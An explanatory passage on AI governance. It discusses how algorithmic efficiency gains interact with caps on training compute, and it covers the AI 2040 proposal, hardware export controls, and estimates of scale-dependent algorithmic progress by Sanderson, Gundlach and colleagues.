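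If efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap would match a present-day run of $10^{26}$ FLOPs after about four years. It would take seven years if the compute needed halves every 13 months, and about 29 with constant gains of 17 percent a year. Automated research could shorten all these periods. A single steeper exponent like those described above would give a 36-fold gain at the cap and leave a gap of less than threefold. A cap on run size also doesn't prevent developers from improving their data or distilling existing larger models.

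AI 2040, another proposal that Forethought's notes discuss, takes the opposite approach. It would slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOPs by 2035. This looks less promising if gains depend on scale. Over that range, the efficiency gain from a method with the Transformer's advantage in slope would grow about 210-fold without any new research. Larger runs would also make such methods easier to notice.

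Sanderson and colleagues agree that restricting hardware would slow progress, because the methods with the largest gains help mainly in large training runs. But they argue that hardware controls alone are insufficient, because researchers could still find improvements that work at any scale. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite American restrictions on chip exports. Regulators who use a training-compute threshold to identify advanced models could miss models that become more capable without crossing it. Sanderson and colleagues therefore want governments to follow algorithmic research as well, though they acknowledge serious political and practical obstacles.

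The experiments by Sanderson and colleagues give limited evidence that progress would continue. Layer normalization and rotary encoding help small models, but developers already use these or similar methods almost everywhere. The success of these methods shows that useful scale-invariant ideas have existed, but it doesn't show how many remain. DeepSeek-V3 is also an imperfect example, because Sanderson and colleagues class its mixture-of-experts design as most useful at large scale.

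Scale dependence also favours large developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023 for runs of $10^{16}$ FLOPs, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. They write that frontier developers gained by a factor of tens of thousands, but their revised total for 2023 is 3,360-fold, which is still about 168 times the gain at the small scale.

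Small developers benefit fully from efficiency gains that are the same at every scale, and can test them with little compute. Sanderson and colleagues still expect large laboratories to have an advantage, because when each test needs little compute, a laboratory with many chips can test far more ideas and automate much of the search.
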